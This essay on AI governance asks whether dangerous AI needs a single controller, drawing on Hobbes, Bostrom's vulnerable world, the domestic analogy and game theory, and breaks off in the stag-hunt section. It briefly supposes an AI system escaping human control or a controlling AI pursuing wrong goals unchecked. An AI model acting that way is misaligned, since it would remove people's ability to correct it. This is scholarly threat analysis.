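# Order without a sovereign: can dangerous AI be restrained without a single controller?

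## The case for a single controller of dangerous AI

Political theorists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a common ruler, not disorder. The world's states are in anarchy even in peacetime, because no government stands above them. A sovereign is a body with final authority and a monopoly on legitimate force over everyone in its domain. Order is a settled pattern of conduct in which actors can count on one another to refrain from certain harms. Political thinkers have long disputed how much order, if any, is possible without a sovereign.

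Dangerous AI means systems that could cause mass harm through misuse, through loss of human control, or by giving one side a decisive military advantage. Frontier developers, the firms and state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time, compete with one another, and no authority rules over all of them. Some writers conclude that only a body with a monopoly of force could keep these developers, and the states behind them, from causing a catastrophe. This is called the Leviathan argument, after Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which made the same case about people.

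### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651) starts from the claim that people are equally vulnerable. They differ in strength and wit, but never by so much that anyone is safe, because the weakest can still kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. Since nobody is plainly outmatched, two people who want the same thing can each hope to get it, and they become enemies.

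Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; mistrust, which he calls "diffidence" and which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. Mistrust is the most important to his argument. A person who cannot be sure of his neighbours has no better protection than to master them before they can master him, which Hobbes calls anticipation. Because some people enjoy conquest beyond what their security requires, even those who would happily stay within modest bounds cannot survive for long on defence alone. The argument does not require everyone to be wicked, or even selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, scholars now widely reject the once dominant view that Hobbes built his moral theory on universal selfishness.

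Hobbes defines war more broadly than usual, as any period when people know that others are willing to fight. War in this sense is like bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Peace therefore requires assurance that others will not fight. A year without fighting still counts as war if everyone sleeps beside a weapon, and in such a year people have little reason to plant, build or trade.

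In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, the book's fourteenth chapter, Hobbes argues that reason recommends an agreement to stop, in which each person lays down the right to do anything he likes, provided that others do the same. But whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so exposes himself to an enemy. Any reasonable suspicion therefore voids a covenant (a promise of future performance) where no common power stands over both parties. Hobbes looks for substitutes for such a power. Pride in keeping one's word is real but too rare to rely on, and oaths work only through fear of God. Fear of other people would be more dependable, but before there is a state, nobody knows who is stronger until they fight.

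In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and he then rejects the alternatives to a sovereign. A small alliance fails because a slight addition to the other side tips the balance and invites attack. A great multitude without common direction fails because its members disagree about how to use their strength, and turn on one another once they have no outside enemy. A commander appointed for a single war fails because the unity dissolves with victory. Hobbes concludes that everyone must permanently authorize one person or one assembly to act for them, on condition that everyone else does the same. With a sovereign in place, he argues, the fear of being cheated is no longer reasonable, so whoever has to perform their side of an agreement first can do so safely.

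### The argument restated for AI

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) supplies a link from Hobbes to technology. Its reading is that Hobbes's case rests on a kind of negative externality, a cost that one person's conduct imposes on others. The more a technology empowers individuals, the more room there is for them to collide, and where the cost of living side by side is high, one tends to find either civil conflict or a draconian enforcer. Dangerous AI would push that cost very high indeed. In numbered form the argument runs:

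1. Several actors will be able to build or obtain dangerous AI, and none can make itself safe from the others by its own strength.
2. Competition, mistrust or ambition will give some of them reason to press ahead, even where all would be better off if all held back.
3. Because a lead in AI may be decisive, even a cautious actor has reason to move before its rivals do.
4. Between rivals with no enforcer above them a promise to hold back is worth little, since whoever keeps it first is exposed if the others cheat.
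5. No arrangement short of a monopoly of force can restrain the actors.
6. A single controller is achievable, would in fact restrain them, and would be less dangerous than going without one.

It follows that dangerous AI should be under a single controller.

The argument depends most on premise 5. Someone can accept the first four premises and still deny the conclusion, because those premises describe a problem without saying how to solve it. Hobbes defends his own version of premise 5 by ruling out the alternatives, which works only if he has considered all of them. Much of the modern rebuttal proposes others: informal norms in close-knit groups, shared management of a common resource, the institutions that states have built among themselves, and the overlapping bodies that now deal with AI.

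Other mechanisms challenge earlier steps in the argument. Reciprocity, where each party answers cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation, challenges premise 4 because the parties then enforce the bargain on each other. The history of nuclear weapons bears on premise 3, because nuclear rivals strongly feared one another yet did not strike. State control over firms and individuals would reduce the number of independent actors in premise 1. And if anarchy tends to produce a dominant enforcer without anyone planning it, the question in premise 6 of whether to create one may be partly moot.

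The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* sorts the standard objections to a common global authority into claims that it is infeasible, undesirable, or unnecessary. The first two are objections to premise 6. The third denies premise 5, and is the one that the record of anarchic systems can support.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The most developed modern argument similar to Hobbes's is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

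Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard", and imagines instead that anyone could release the same energy by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would see the danger and want to keep it secret, but he could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt and the government shut down university physics, dismissed researchers would guess the reason, somebody would leak it, and scientists abroad would find it for themselves. The remaining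 option would be to confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, and to enforce the ban with informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions, while people destroyed one city after another. This is Bostrom's optimistic version, and in the pessimistic one factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

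- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept so reliably that it is virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

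Bostrom then distinguishes four ways a technology could be a black ball. They need different remedies, and a single controller would work better for some than for others.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, the "easy nukes" case, mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual will bring it about. Whether civilization survives depends on both how easy the weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same group could in the same time make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Deterrence does not work on people who do not care what happens to them. The only general remedy he sees is extraordinarily extensive preventive policing. He sketches a version in which everyone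 wears a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones that AI monitors in real time. He calculates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, the destructive actors are few and powerful, and their motives are ordinary. Bostrom calls his example "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, mainly on submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate, and strategists widely credit this with steadying the Cold War. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war. Hobbes called this kind of preemptive attack anticipation. Bostrom puts a race to develop machine superintelligence in the same category. A leading developer might have to choose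 between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take bigger risks.

Type-2b covers harms that no single actor could cause, but to which many actors each have reason to contribute a little. Bostrom's example is a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that ordinary emissions lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3. Type-0 covers harms caused by bad luck. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 that American scientists had calculated, because they had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope. Civilization could not recover from a similar mistake about a technology that can end it.

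Type-0 vulnerabilities are a problem for the Leviathan argument. Bostrom defines them as cases where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead, because they misjudged the risk. A single controller helps only if it is also more careful than the rivals it replaces. Part of the worry about losing control of an AI system is that its developers will misjudge the risk in this way. A sole developer under no pressure from rivals can be more cautious, but everyone bears the consequences if it is wrong.

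For the other types, Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilize the world would need much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance among them. This falls short of premise 5. He asks for the power to settle coordination problems with the highest stakes, and he allows that powerful multilateral institutions might provide it, or that, in theory, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would do. The governance he has in mind could leave states free in nearly everything else. He also doesn't recommend it outright. A world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress for good, and surveillance on this scale would help despots, so he declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

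He does doubt that cooperation will arise just because it is needed. For decades both superpowers accepted that they lived under threat of annihilation, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Agreements take years to negotiate, whereas a new vulnerability might leave only hours or days to respond. This is a serious point in favour of premise 5, although it counts more against slow institutions than against decentralization itself.

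Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if humanity stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. He also notes that the answer depends on more than physics. For example, whether a pathogen can start a pandemic depends partly on its hosts' immune systems. People can therefore make the world somewhat less vulnerable by building defences, without first settling who rules.

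### The AI Leviathan

One proposal is to create an "AI Leviathan", a term that writers on AI governance take from Hobbes. It refers to a single AI system under firm human control, or a single agency equipped with advanced AI, that has the power to keep humanity safe from AI catastrophe. The Leviathan would do this mainly by enforcing a monopoly on the development of the most transformative systems.

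A single controller could arise in two ways. The first developer to reach dangerous AI could use its advantage to impose a monopoly alone, or several actors could set up the controller together to escape the dangers of a world with many rival systems. Both have nuclear precedents. In 1945 Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary lead in atomic weapons to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary, while Albert Einstein hoped for a world government by consent. The two routes also match Hobbes's distinction, in chapter 17 of Leviathan, between a commonwealth created by force ("by acquisition") and one created by agreement ("by institution").

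Creating the controller by agreement is in tension with premise 4, which holds that rivals cannot trust one another's promises without an enforcer. They would have to trust one another's promise to create the enforcer, and if they can keep that promise, promises among rivals are more reliable than premise 4 allows. A defender can reply that a single handover, which everyone completes at the same moment, is easier to trust than restraint that everyone must keep up for decades. That may be true, but a defender who says this concedes that some important bargains hold without an enforcer. Creating the controller by force avoids this problem but raises a worse one. If rivals expect the winner to impose its will, they have strong reason to race or to sabotage one another.

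Either route could succeed and still end badly. If the controlling system pursues the wrong goals, its monopoly would leave nobody able to stop it, and mistakes in its design could become permanent. Limiting its power would reduce that danger but might also weaken its enforcement. The proposal leaves open who would build the system and whose interests it would serve.

The Foundation for American Innovation uses "AI Leviathan" in a second sense, which can mislead readers. There the term means a state that monopolizes AI in order to watch everyone, an outcome the foundation wants to avoid. It hopes for a middle way between that and a degenerate anarchy.

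### Two claims about sovereigns

"We can do without a Leviathan" can mean that the world needs no sovereign above states, or that people need no sovereign at all. Someone who holds the first view may fully accept police, courts and prisons inside each country. The second view, held by anarchists in the ordinary political sense, is a much stronger claim.

*A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* observes that many people accept Hobbes's case for a sovereign within the nation, and argues that it extends to the world as well, citing the European war that broke out in 2022 and the environmental crisis. Hobbes himself thought that independent kings live in a posture of war, but that their subjects do not suffer the misery of individuals living without law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most liberal theorists who reject world government still want authoritative global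 institutions that reduce the traditional powers of states.

Bostrom's default condition has the same two levels. There is anarchy at the top, because nothing reliably restrains states, and a degree of anarchy at the bottom, because even well-run states cannot prevent every murder. Most of the evidence against the Leviathan argument concerns the top. It shows states, or other organized groups, restraining one another without a ruler, on the assumption that each state keeps its own people in check. That evidence can apply to a Type-2a danger, such as a race between governments. It applies to a Type-1 danger, where the threat is a handful of people with a capable model and no interest in survival, only if states really do control what happens on their territory.

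### What the rebuttal has to show

Order is clearly possible without a ruler. Even Hobbes acknowledges some such order when he writes that the robbing families of earlier times followed laws of honour that required them to spare their victims' lives and farming tools. The question is how reliable such an order is and how reliable it needs to be.

Whether dangerous AI can be restrained without a single controller depends on whether the harm can be undone. A village that settles its disputes by gossip and grudges can survive a bad year. In Bostrom's climate example, society can tolerate a few polluters breaking the rules because the damage accumulates slowly and the authorities can hold them to account afterwards. A single engineered pandemic, or an AI system that permanently escapes control, leaves no chance to retaliate or repair the rules.

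If an order fails catastrophically with probability *p* in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is only about 37 per cent, so a yearly success rate that would be excellent in most of politics is far too low here. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

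A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eighty years without a catastrophe rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only annual risks above roughly 3.7 per cent. Hobbes similarly held that the absence of battle is not yet peace. We also need to know why the actors held back, so that we can judge whether the same causes will be present when the actors are frontier developers and the weapon is AI.

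The single controller has to meet the same standard. It too has some yearly chance of failing, through error, capture or tyranny, and its failures may be just as permanent. The rebuttal therefore only has to show that the best available form of decentralized restraint is less likely to end in irreversible disaster than the best sovereign anyone could actually build, counting the risks of the struggle to build one.

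## Reasoning from persons to states to AI developers

Hobbes argued that people need a common ruler to live in peace. The Leviathan argument extends his conclusion to states and frontier developers through the domestic analogy, the reasoning that states need the same things to live in peace as individuals do. Someone who rejects the analogy can accept Hobbes's argument about people and still doubt that rival AI powers need a common ruler.

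The standard definition of the domestic analogy comes from *Society and Anarchy in International Relations*, a 1966 essay by Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations who opposed it. According to the analogy, "the need of individual men to stand in awe of a common power" is a reason to think that states must do the same, and so the world needs a copy of the institutions that keep order inside a country. Suganami (1985), in *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945*, traced this reasoning through more than a century of peace plans and found that neither its supporters nor its critics had made clear what counted as an instance of it.

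### What the analogy claims

Suganami takes his model case from James Lorimer, a nineteenth-century Edinburgh jurist who designed an international government. In outline, Lorimer argued as follows:

1. Experience everywhere shows that individuals need a government with a legislature, courts and an executive if they are to live together in an orderly way.
2. States are like individuals.
3. Therefore states need an international government with the same three branches.

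The conclusion is only as good as the evidence for step 1 and the likeness in step 2. Suganami contrasts this kind of argument with one made in 1935 by Charles Manning, one of the founders of international relations as an academic subject in Britain. Manning said he would accept the domestic analogy "for once", and argued that a system of collective security, like any domestic regime, would work only if enough of its members were willing to put up with it. Suganami points out that this is not an analogy, because it has to be true of any system that people operate. Nobody needs to show that states resemble persons in order to apply it to them.

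The same distinction applies to premise 5 of the Leviathan argument, that only a monopoly of force can restrain the actors. If a defender means this as a law covering actors of every kind, one well-attested exception refutes it. If he means it as an analogy with the people in Hobbes's state of nature, an exception among, say, medieval merchants does little to weaken it, but he has to show that states and AI developers resemble Hobbes's people in the respects that make a sovereign necessary.

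Proposals also differ in how much of domestic order they copy. The most ambitious would turn existing states into provinces of a world state. Milder ones leave states sovereign but bring their dealings under courts, compulsory arbitration or a ban on the use of force, all modelled on domestic law. Suganami describes an intermediate proposal, a supranational body that directly controls what citizens do in a few limited areas. An agency with a monopoly on the most capable AI systems would be closest to this intermediate design, since it would govern one activity and could leave the rest of government to states. Objections to a world state, such as the danger that it would crush local liberty, therefore apply to the agency with less certainty. How much less depends on whether an agency that controlled such systems could be kept from extending its power beyond them.

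### Where the argument about AI depends on it

Suganami separates proposals whose purpose is "international", such as peace between states, from those whose purpose is "cross-national". His example of the second kind is a proposal for an international planning agency that would create jobs in each member country. Unemployment is a problem for ordinary people, and the agency's supporters can think it needs handling at a larger scale without comparing a state to a person.

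Bostrom's types of vulnerability divide along similar lines. A race between governments toward superintelligence, his Type-2a case, is an international problem, and anyone who argues from Hobbes that those governments need a common ruler is using the domestic analogy. In the Type-1 case, where a few individuals could kill millions, the argument for a worldwide authority can be cross-national. A pathogen released in any country could reach all the others, so one might want the same policing everywhere. Refuting the domestic analogy would not refute this argument.

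Two AI companies in the same country already live under a common power that can fine, inspect or close them, so they are not in anarchy. Hobbes's reasoning applies to them as it does to any other subjects, and if they still run dangerous races, the fault lies with how their sovereign uses its power. Firms under different governments lack a common ruler, but each has a state above it that can restrain it or urge it on, and a bargain between those states could bind both firms. The analogy therefore applies mainly to states.

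### Bull's replies

Bull's first objection is that relations between states do not look much like Hobbes's state of nature. There, people have no industry or trade, no law, and no settled property, because they spend all their strength on staying alive. States have all three, even though they never stop preparing for war.

Hobbes noticed part of this himself. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he likens kings to gladiators in a posture of war and offers them as proof that the state of nature is real. But he adds that kings spare their subjects the misery of lawless individuals, because "they uphold thereby, the industry of their subjects". The armed sovereigns who make the world anarchic also let people farm, trade and sleep behind their borders. Hobbes's qualification makes it harder to argue from his work to world government. Suganami found that Frederick Schuman, a critic of the system of states,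 had replaced that sentence with an ellipsis when he quoted the passage.

Hobbes's remark about industry supports Bull's case where ordinary life is concerned, since two countries may both grow richer as they compete in AI. But good years, like a clean record, are weak evidence of how great the risk of a rare disaster is. Where one failure could be final, comfort in the meantime matters less than Hobbes or Bull allowed.

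Bull's next objection is about individuals rather than states. Even within a country, he argued, fear of the government is only one source of order. People also follow rules because each benefits when the others do, because they feel part of a community, and out of habit. He also noted that stateless peoples have maintained tolerable security, kept agreements and respected possessions in their own ways. If Bull is right, step 1 of Lorimer's argument is false as it stands.

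This is a good objection to the claim that a sovereign is always necessary, but the evidence from inside modern states needs careful interpretation. Neighbours who settle a quarrel over a fence out of mutual interest know that a court exists. Without the court, some would behave just as well, but others would not, and a few of these would be enough to make everyone else start locking their doors. Stateless societies offer cleaner evidence because informal sources of order have to work unaided there, but these societies have usually been small.

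Bull's best-known objection is that states are very unlike persons. In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Bull (1981) drew on Spinoza and Clausewitz to explain why. Spinoza observed that sleep overcomes an individual every day, illness often, and old age eventually, whereas a commonwealth can keep up a defence that does not depend on any one member. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, held that war is always a succession of blows rather than a single instantaneous one, and that each blow gives both sides a chance to think again. He also held that even a defeated state may recover, which a murdered person cannot do.

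States are also unequally vulnerable. Hobbes's people fear one another because the weakest can kill the strongest, but Luxembourg could not have done the same to Germany. Bull's own examples are island powers, which for long periods were safer than continental ones, and Canada between the wars. Canada was called a "fireproof house" at the time, while Belgium was on the front line. He thought this inequality was a basic condition of the order that developed among states. It lets a few great powers settle matters that many equal states would have to fight over, and it gives small powers reason to accommodate large ones.

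Finally, a person cut off from all cooperation lives badly and dies early. Most states have been able to feed, clothe and police themselves with far less outside help than a person needs, so they can tolerate a degree of disorder that individuals would find unbearable.

Suganami objects that Bull's reasoning shifts between people and states, so it is unclear for whom anarchy is more tolerable among states than among individuals. The point about industry concerns actual people, whose lives go better in a world of states than in no state at all. The points about vulnerability, equality and self-sufficiency compare people with states treated as if they were people. But a state's "death" may mean only that its provinces come under new rule, or it may mean that everyone in them dies. The difference matters greatly to the inhabitants, who were the subject of Hobbes's argument.

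Bull also objected to reasoning by analogy in general. According to *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986), he thought that trying to understand one thing by analogy with another was "a sign of infancy in a subject". By that standard, the study of AI governance is still very young because it relies on such analogies.

### Why Hobbes stopped at the state

Hobbes thought anarchy was dangerous, yet he did not ask kings to submit to a greater Leviathan. Bull thinks the idea of a covenant among sovereigns never occurred to him. Hobbes came closest in *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, where he criticizes princes for favouring their neighbours' rebels. He writes that they should first make a league against rebellion and fight one another afterwards if they must. This is an alliance with no common power above it, but it matches one possible bargain over AI fairly well, because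 rival governments can share an interest in keeping dangerous systems away from private groups even while they compete with each other.

Bull doubts that Hobbes was being inconsistent. One of the main reasons individuals form a commonwealth is that they need a group large and durable enough to resist outside attack. Humanity as a whole has no outside enemy. An AI system that escaped human control might come close to being one, and to that extent the pressure toward a common defence would be greater than in ordinary rivalry between states. People would have to recognize the enemy in time, though, and agree that it threatened all of them more than they threatened each other.

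Hobbes's theory offers much less basis for resisting a world government that arrives by conquest. On his account, people owe obedience to a sovereign who protects them. Once their own sovereign can no longer do so, they may submit to a conqueror who will. Bull imagines a new Alexander on the verge of universal monarchy, with other governments no longer able to defend anyone, and concludes that a consistent Hobbesian would seem bound to submit. Statesmen have usually resisted such a power on grounds that have no place in Hobbes's system, including the balance of power and the right of nations to independence. In one of Hobbes's dialogues, a student asks why the English should be worse off under a foreign ruler than under their own king, if both have absolute power over them. The student is told to remember how the Normans humiliated the English after 1066. Bull calls this a good answer, but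 not one that can be drawn from *Leviathan*.

Suppose one developer, or the government behind it, gained an overwhelming lead in AI and offered everyone protection in exchange for obedience. Under Hobbes's theory, the rest of the world would have little reason to refuse, provided the protection was real. That ought to worry those who use the theory to argue for a controller created by agreement, because the theory equally supports a controller that gained power by winning a race.

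Grewal (2016), in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, offers a different explanation of why Hobbes stopped at the state. According to Grewal, Hobbes thought the "well-ordered commonwealth" was the remedy for disorder both within and between states, so the two remedies were identical rather than analogous. A state that could secure peace at home was unlikely to wage aggressive war abroad, so if Hobbes's political reforms had succeeded everywhere, conflict between states would have eased without a global sovereign. Grewal calls this position "realist-utopian" and sees a similarity to Kant, whom textbooks usually present as Hobbes's opposite.

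Bull's reading conflicts with this, because he finds in Hobbes no belief that one kind of government behaves differently abroad from another. Grewal concedes that Hobbes implied his view more often than he stated it, so anyone setting it out must reconstruct parts of it. Even if the reconstruction is right, good order at home seems to remedy some causes of war better than others. It might well reduce the desire for gain and glory, but it would do less about mistrust, which Hobbes thought affected cautious people as well as aggressive ones. A well-governed country that does not know what its rival's laboratories are doing still has reason to speed up work in its own.

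### The case for keeping the analogy

Bull's replies have met several serious objections, one of which avoids his comparison of states with persons. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* starts from individuals, whose safety and interests are, for Hobbes, the only source of a government's value. On this view, states have no worth of their own and borders are arbitrary, so people have reason to want a larger unit if it would protect them better. The article adds that people in Hobbes's state of nature form coalitions, though they cannot be sure their allies will remain reliable. The state of nature then looks much more like international politics than Bull's contrast suggests.

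Under this argument, the answer to Suganami's question is that anarchy has to be tolerable to individuals. But the case for world government then depends on how the risks of a sovereign compare with those of its alternatives, which no interpretation of Hobbes can settle.

Charles Beitz's *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) attacked both the analogy and one of Bull's replies to it. Beitz argued that international relations would match Hobbes's state of nature only if states were the only important actors, had roughly equal power, could run their internal affairs independently of one another, and could not reliably expect others to keep to rules without an enforcer. He denied that the world met these conditions. The failure of the third condition also weakens Bull's reply, because if trade and investment tie countries' economies together, states are much less self-sufficient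 than Bull claimed. Beitz also argued that economic interdependence had made the world enough like a single society for principles of distributive justice to apply across it. If he was right, experience from within states is harder to dismiss as irrelevant to relations between them.

Interdependence does not by itself show that states need a sovereign. A country that relies on its neighbours for fuel or machinery has more to lose from disorder, but its neighbours can also punish it without force, by withholding supplies. The self-sufficiency in Bull's argument makes anarchy easier to endure, but it also gives other states less leverage over any state that breaks the rules.

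The philosopher David Gauthier made a more direct challenge in an appendix to *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), where he argued that nuclear weapons were bringing nations into a true Hobbesian condition. Nuclear powers can destroy one another, as Hobbes's individuals can, so they have acquired the equal vulnerability that Bull says states lack. Bull raised the same objection to his own view in 1981. He wrote that a nuclear war could be the single blow that Clausewitz thought impossible, and that its result could be absolute, since it might end the physical existence of a whole people.

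Bull answers that the spread of nuclear weapons had not made all states equal, and that fear of these weapons had kept the nuclear powers in their gladiators' posture instead of driving them toward a world government. His second point describes what states did without showing that it was wise, and he explicitly leaves open whether nuclear weapons should push states toward a common government. Some of his fellow sceptics changed their minds. Grewal notes that Hans Morgenthau, the leading post-war theorist of power politics among states, came to support a global state because of the danger of nuclear war.

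A better answer to Gauthier than Bull's is that a state with missile submarines can retaliate even after it has been destroyed. Hobbes's people strike first because a dead enemy can't hit back. Such a state is as vulnerable to being destroyed as a person is to being killed, but an attacker gains nothing by striking first, at least while the submarines stay hidden.

Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), generalizes Gauthier's worry. He argues that how much government people need for security depends on how much damage they can do to one another, and how quickly, over a given distance. As weapons improve, anarchy becomes dangerous over larger areas. Arrangements that were safe enough between distant kingdoms with slow armies may be deadly between countries with missiles. Deudney's argument does not depend on states resembling people, so Bull's list of differences between them does not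 refute it. On his view, whether Bull's reassurances hold depends on the technology of the period.

This seems the strongest theoretical support for premise 5, and dangerous AI would plainly raise the destructive power in question. But Deudney regards an unchecked ruler as a threat to security comparable to anarchy. He favours institutions through which states bind one another, rather than submission to a single controller. His argument supports more restraint than the world has now, but leaves open whether a monopoly of force has to supply it.

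### The differences that remain

The table compares five cases on the features that Bull's argument uses. The entries for AI are judgements about possible developments, and those in the last row are especially uncertain.

| | Sudden destruction | Recovery | Self-sufficiency | Equality with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Easy: one blow, even in sleep | None | Low | High: the weakest can kill the strongest |
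| A pre-nuclear state | Rare: war comes as a series of blows | Often possible, even after defeat | High | Low |
| A nuclear state | Possible within hours | Doubtful after a full exchange | Fairly high, though its survival depends on rivals' restraint | High among powers that can retaliate, low between them and the rest |
| An AI firm | A government can close it overnight; rival firms have no lawful way to destroy it | The company may not survive, but its staff and methods can carry on elsewhere | Very low: it needs chips, electricity, capital and legal protection | Varies with its lead, but its own government can overpower it |
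| A state facing a rival's superior AI | Unknown; possible if the AI can disable its defences | Poor if the rival uses its lead to prevent it | Mixed: it may depend on foreign chips or models | Very low |

Bull's contrast between persons and states is strongest for the pre-nuclear state, which differs from a person in every column. Nuclear weapons remove two of these differences, at least between rivals that have them, because a state can then be destroyed suddenly and may not recover. A decisive lead in AI might remove them too, perhaps for more countries. It could also remove the nuclear state's remaining advantage over Hobbes's individual, the ability to retaliate after an attack. An AI system that could locate submarines or paralyse the command of a nuclear force would allow what Bostrom calls a "safe first strike".

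Inequality still distinguishes this case from that of persons, but it is no longer reassuring. Bull assumed a settled ranking in which everyone knows who the great powers are. A race in AI could change the ranking quickly, and states respond to expected changes as well as to the present balance. Suppose that a state would win a war over a prize worth *V* with probability *p* today but only *q* next year, after its rival's AI has improved, and that its losses from fighting would be worth *c*. If it waits, it will have to accept a settlement that reflects its weaker position, worth about *qV*. Attacking now is better for it whenever (*p* − *q*)*V* is greater than *c*. With *V* at 100, *p* at 0.5, *q* at 0.1 and *c* at 30, attacking yields 20 and waiting yields 10. If the ranking were stable, *p* would equal *q* and attacking would never be the better choice. A state that expects to fall behind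 might therefore be most dangerous just before it does.

The comparison is most hopeful on self-sufficiency. The AI firm is less self-sufficient than any state in the table, and its dependence gives others ways to restrain it that are missing from Hobbes's theory. A supplier can refuse it chips, a utility can refuse it power, and a court can refuse to protect its property. States that rely on imported chips are open to some of the same pressure, but their dependence can also provoke them to build their own supply, so the pressure may weaken as it is used.

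Another difference, which holds in every period, is that states are few, last for generations, know who their rivals are, and employ people whose whole job is to watch and negotiate with those rivals. Frontier developers share some of these features, because few organizations can afford to build the most capable systems. A would-be mass murderer with a copied model shares none of them, so we cannot learn how to restrain him from the record of states.

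### From small groups to the world

These doubts about the domestic analogy apply equally to evidence that critics of the Leviathan argument often use. Ranchers have settled disputes over stray cattle with little help from the law, and fishing villages have shared out their waters without a central authority. Inferring that states or AI developers can do likewise means reasoning from small groups to the world. The inference has the same form as Lorimer's: these people manage without a ruler, states are like these people, therefore states can manage without one. Critics who reject step 2 in the argument for a sovereign therefore cannot rely on it to argue for anarchy.

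In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull compared international society with the stateless peoples anthropologists had studied, and found the parallel instructive but limited. Those societies were much smaller than the society of states, and their members generally shared a culture and beliefs that gave their rules authority. States also have no government above them, but they lack most of that shared culture and belief.

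The small cases still have some logical force. If premise 5 rests on a law that no group of any kind can maintain order without a sovereign, a single village that has done so for centuries disproves it. The village doesn't show that nuclear powers, or companies that build dangerous AI, could do the same, but it leaves the possibility open.

Applying a case to a new setting requires identifying the features that made the order work and checking whether the new setting has them. Suppose that gossip restrains a careless rancher because his neighbours can see his cattle in their fields, will deal with him again next month, and can absorb the damage in the meantime. One would then need to know whether AI developers can see what a competitor is training, whether they will still need its cooperation after the next breakthrough, and whether anyone could absorb the damage from a single breach.

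## Reciprocity between repeat players

A rancher who will need his neighbour's help next month has a reason to keep his cattle out of the neighbour's field today, whether or not a court would make him. Most order without a ruler depends at least partly on this kind of reciprocity, which is also the most direct reply to premise 4 of the Leviathan argument.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes it possible to work out when this reply succeeds.

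### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two rivals must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hold back or press ahead with something dangerous. One side's payoffs have standard letters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Press ahead | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so both press ahead and receive P, although both would prefer R.

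In a stag hunt, R > T ≥ P > S. The name comes from a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does too, but a hunter who doubts that his partner will cooperate should go for the rabbit, so distrust can leave both with P.

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need some penalty for cheating. In a stag hunt they need only enough confidence in each other. If *b* is the probability that the other side will hold back, holding back is the better choice in a stag hunt when

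*b* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the required confidence is 50 per cent. If a player who holds back alone is likely to die, S might be −10, and the required confidence rises to about 92 per cent.

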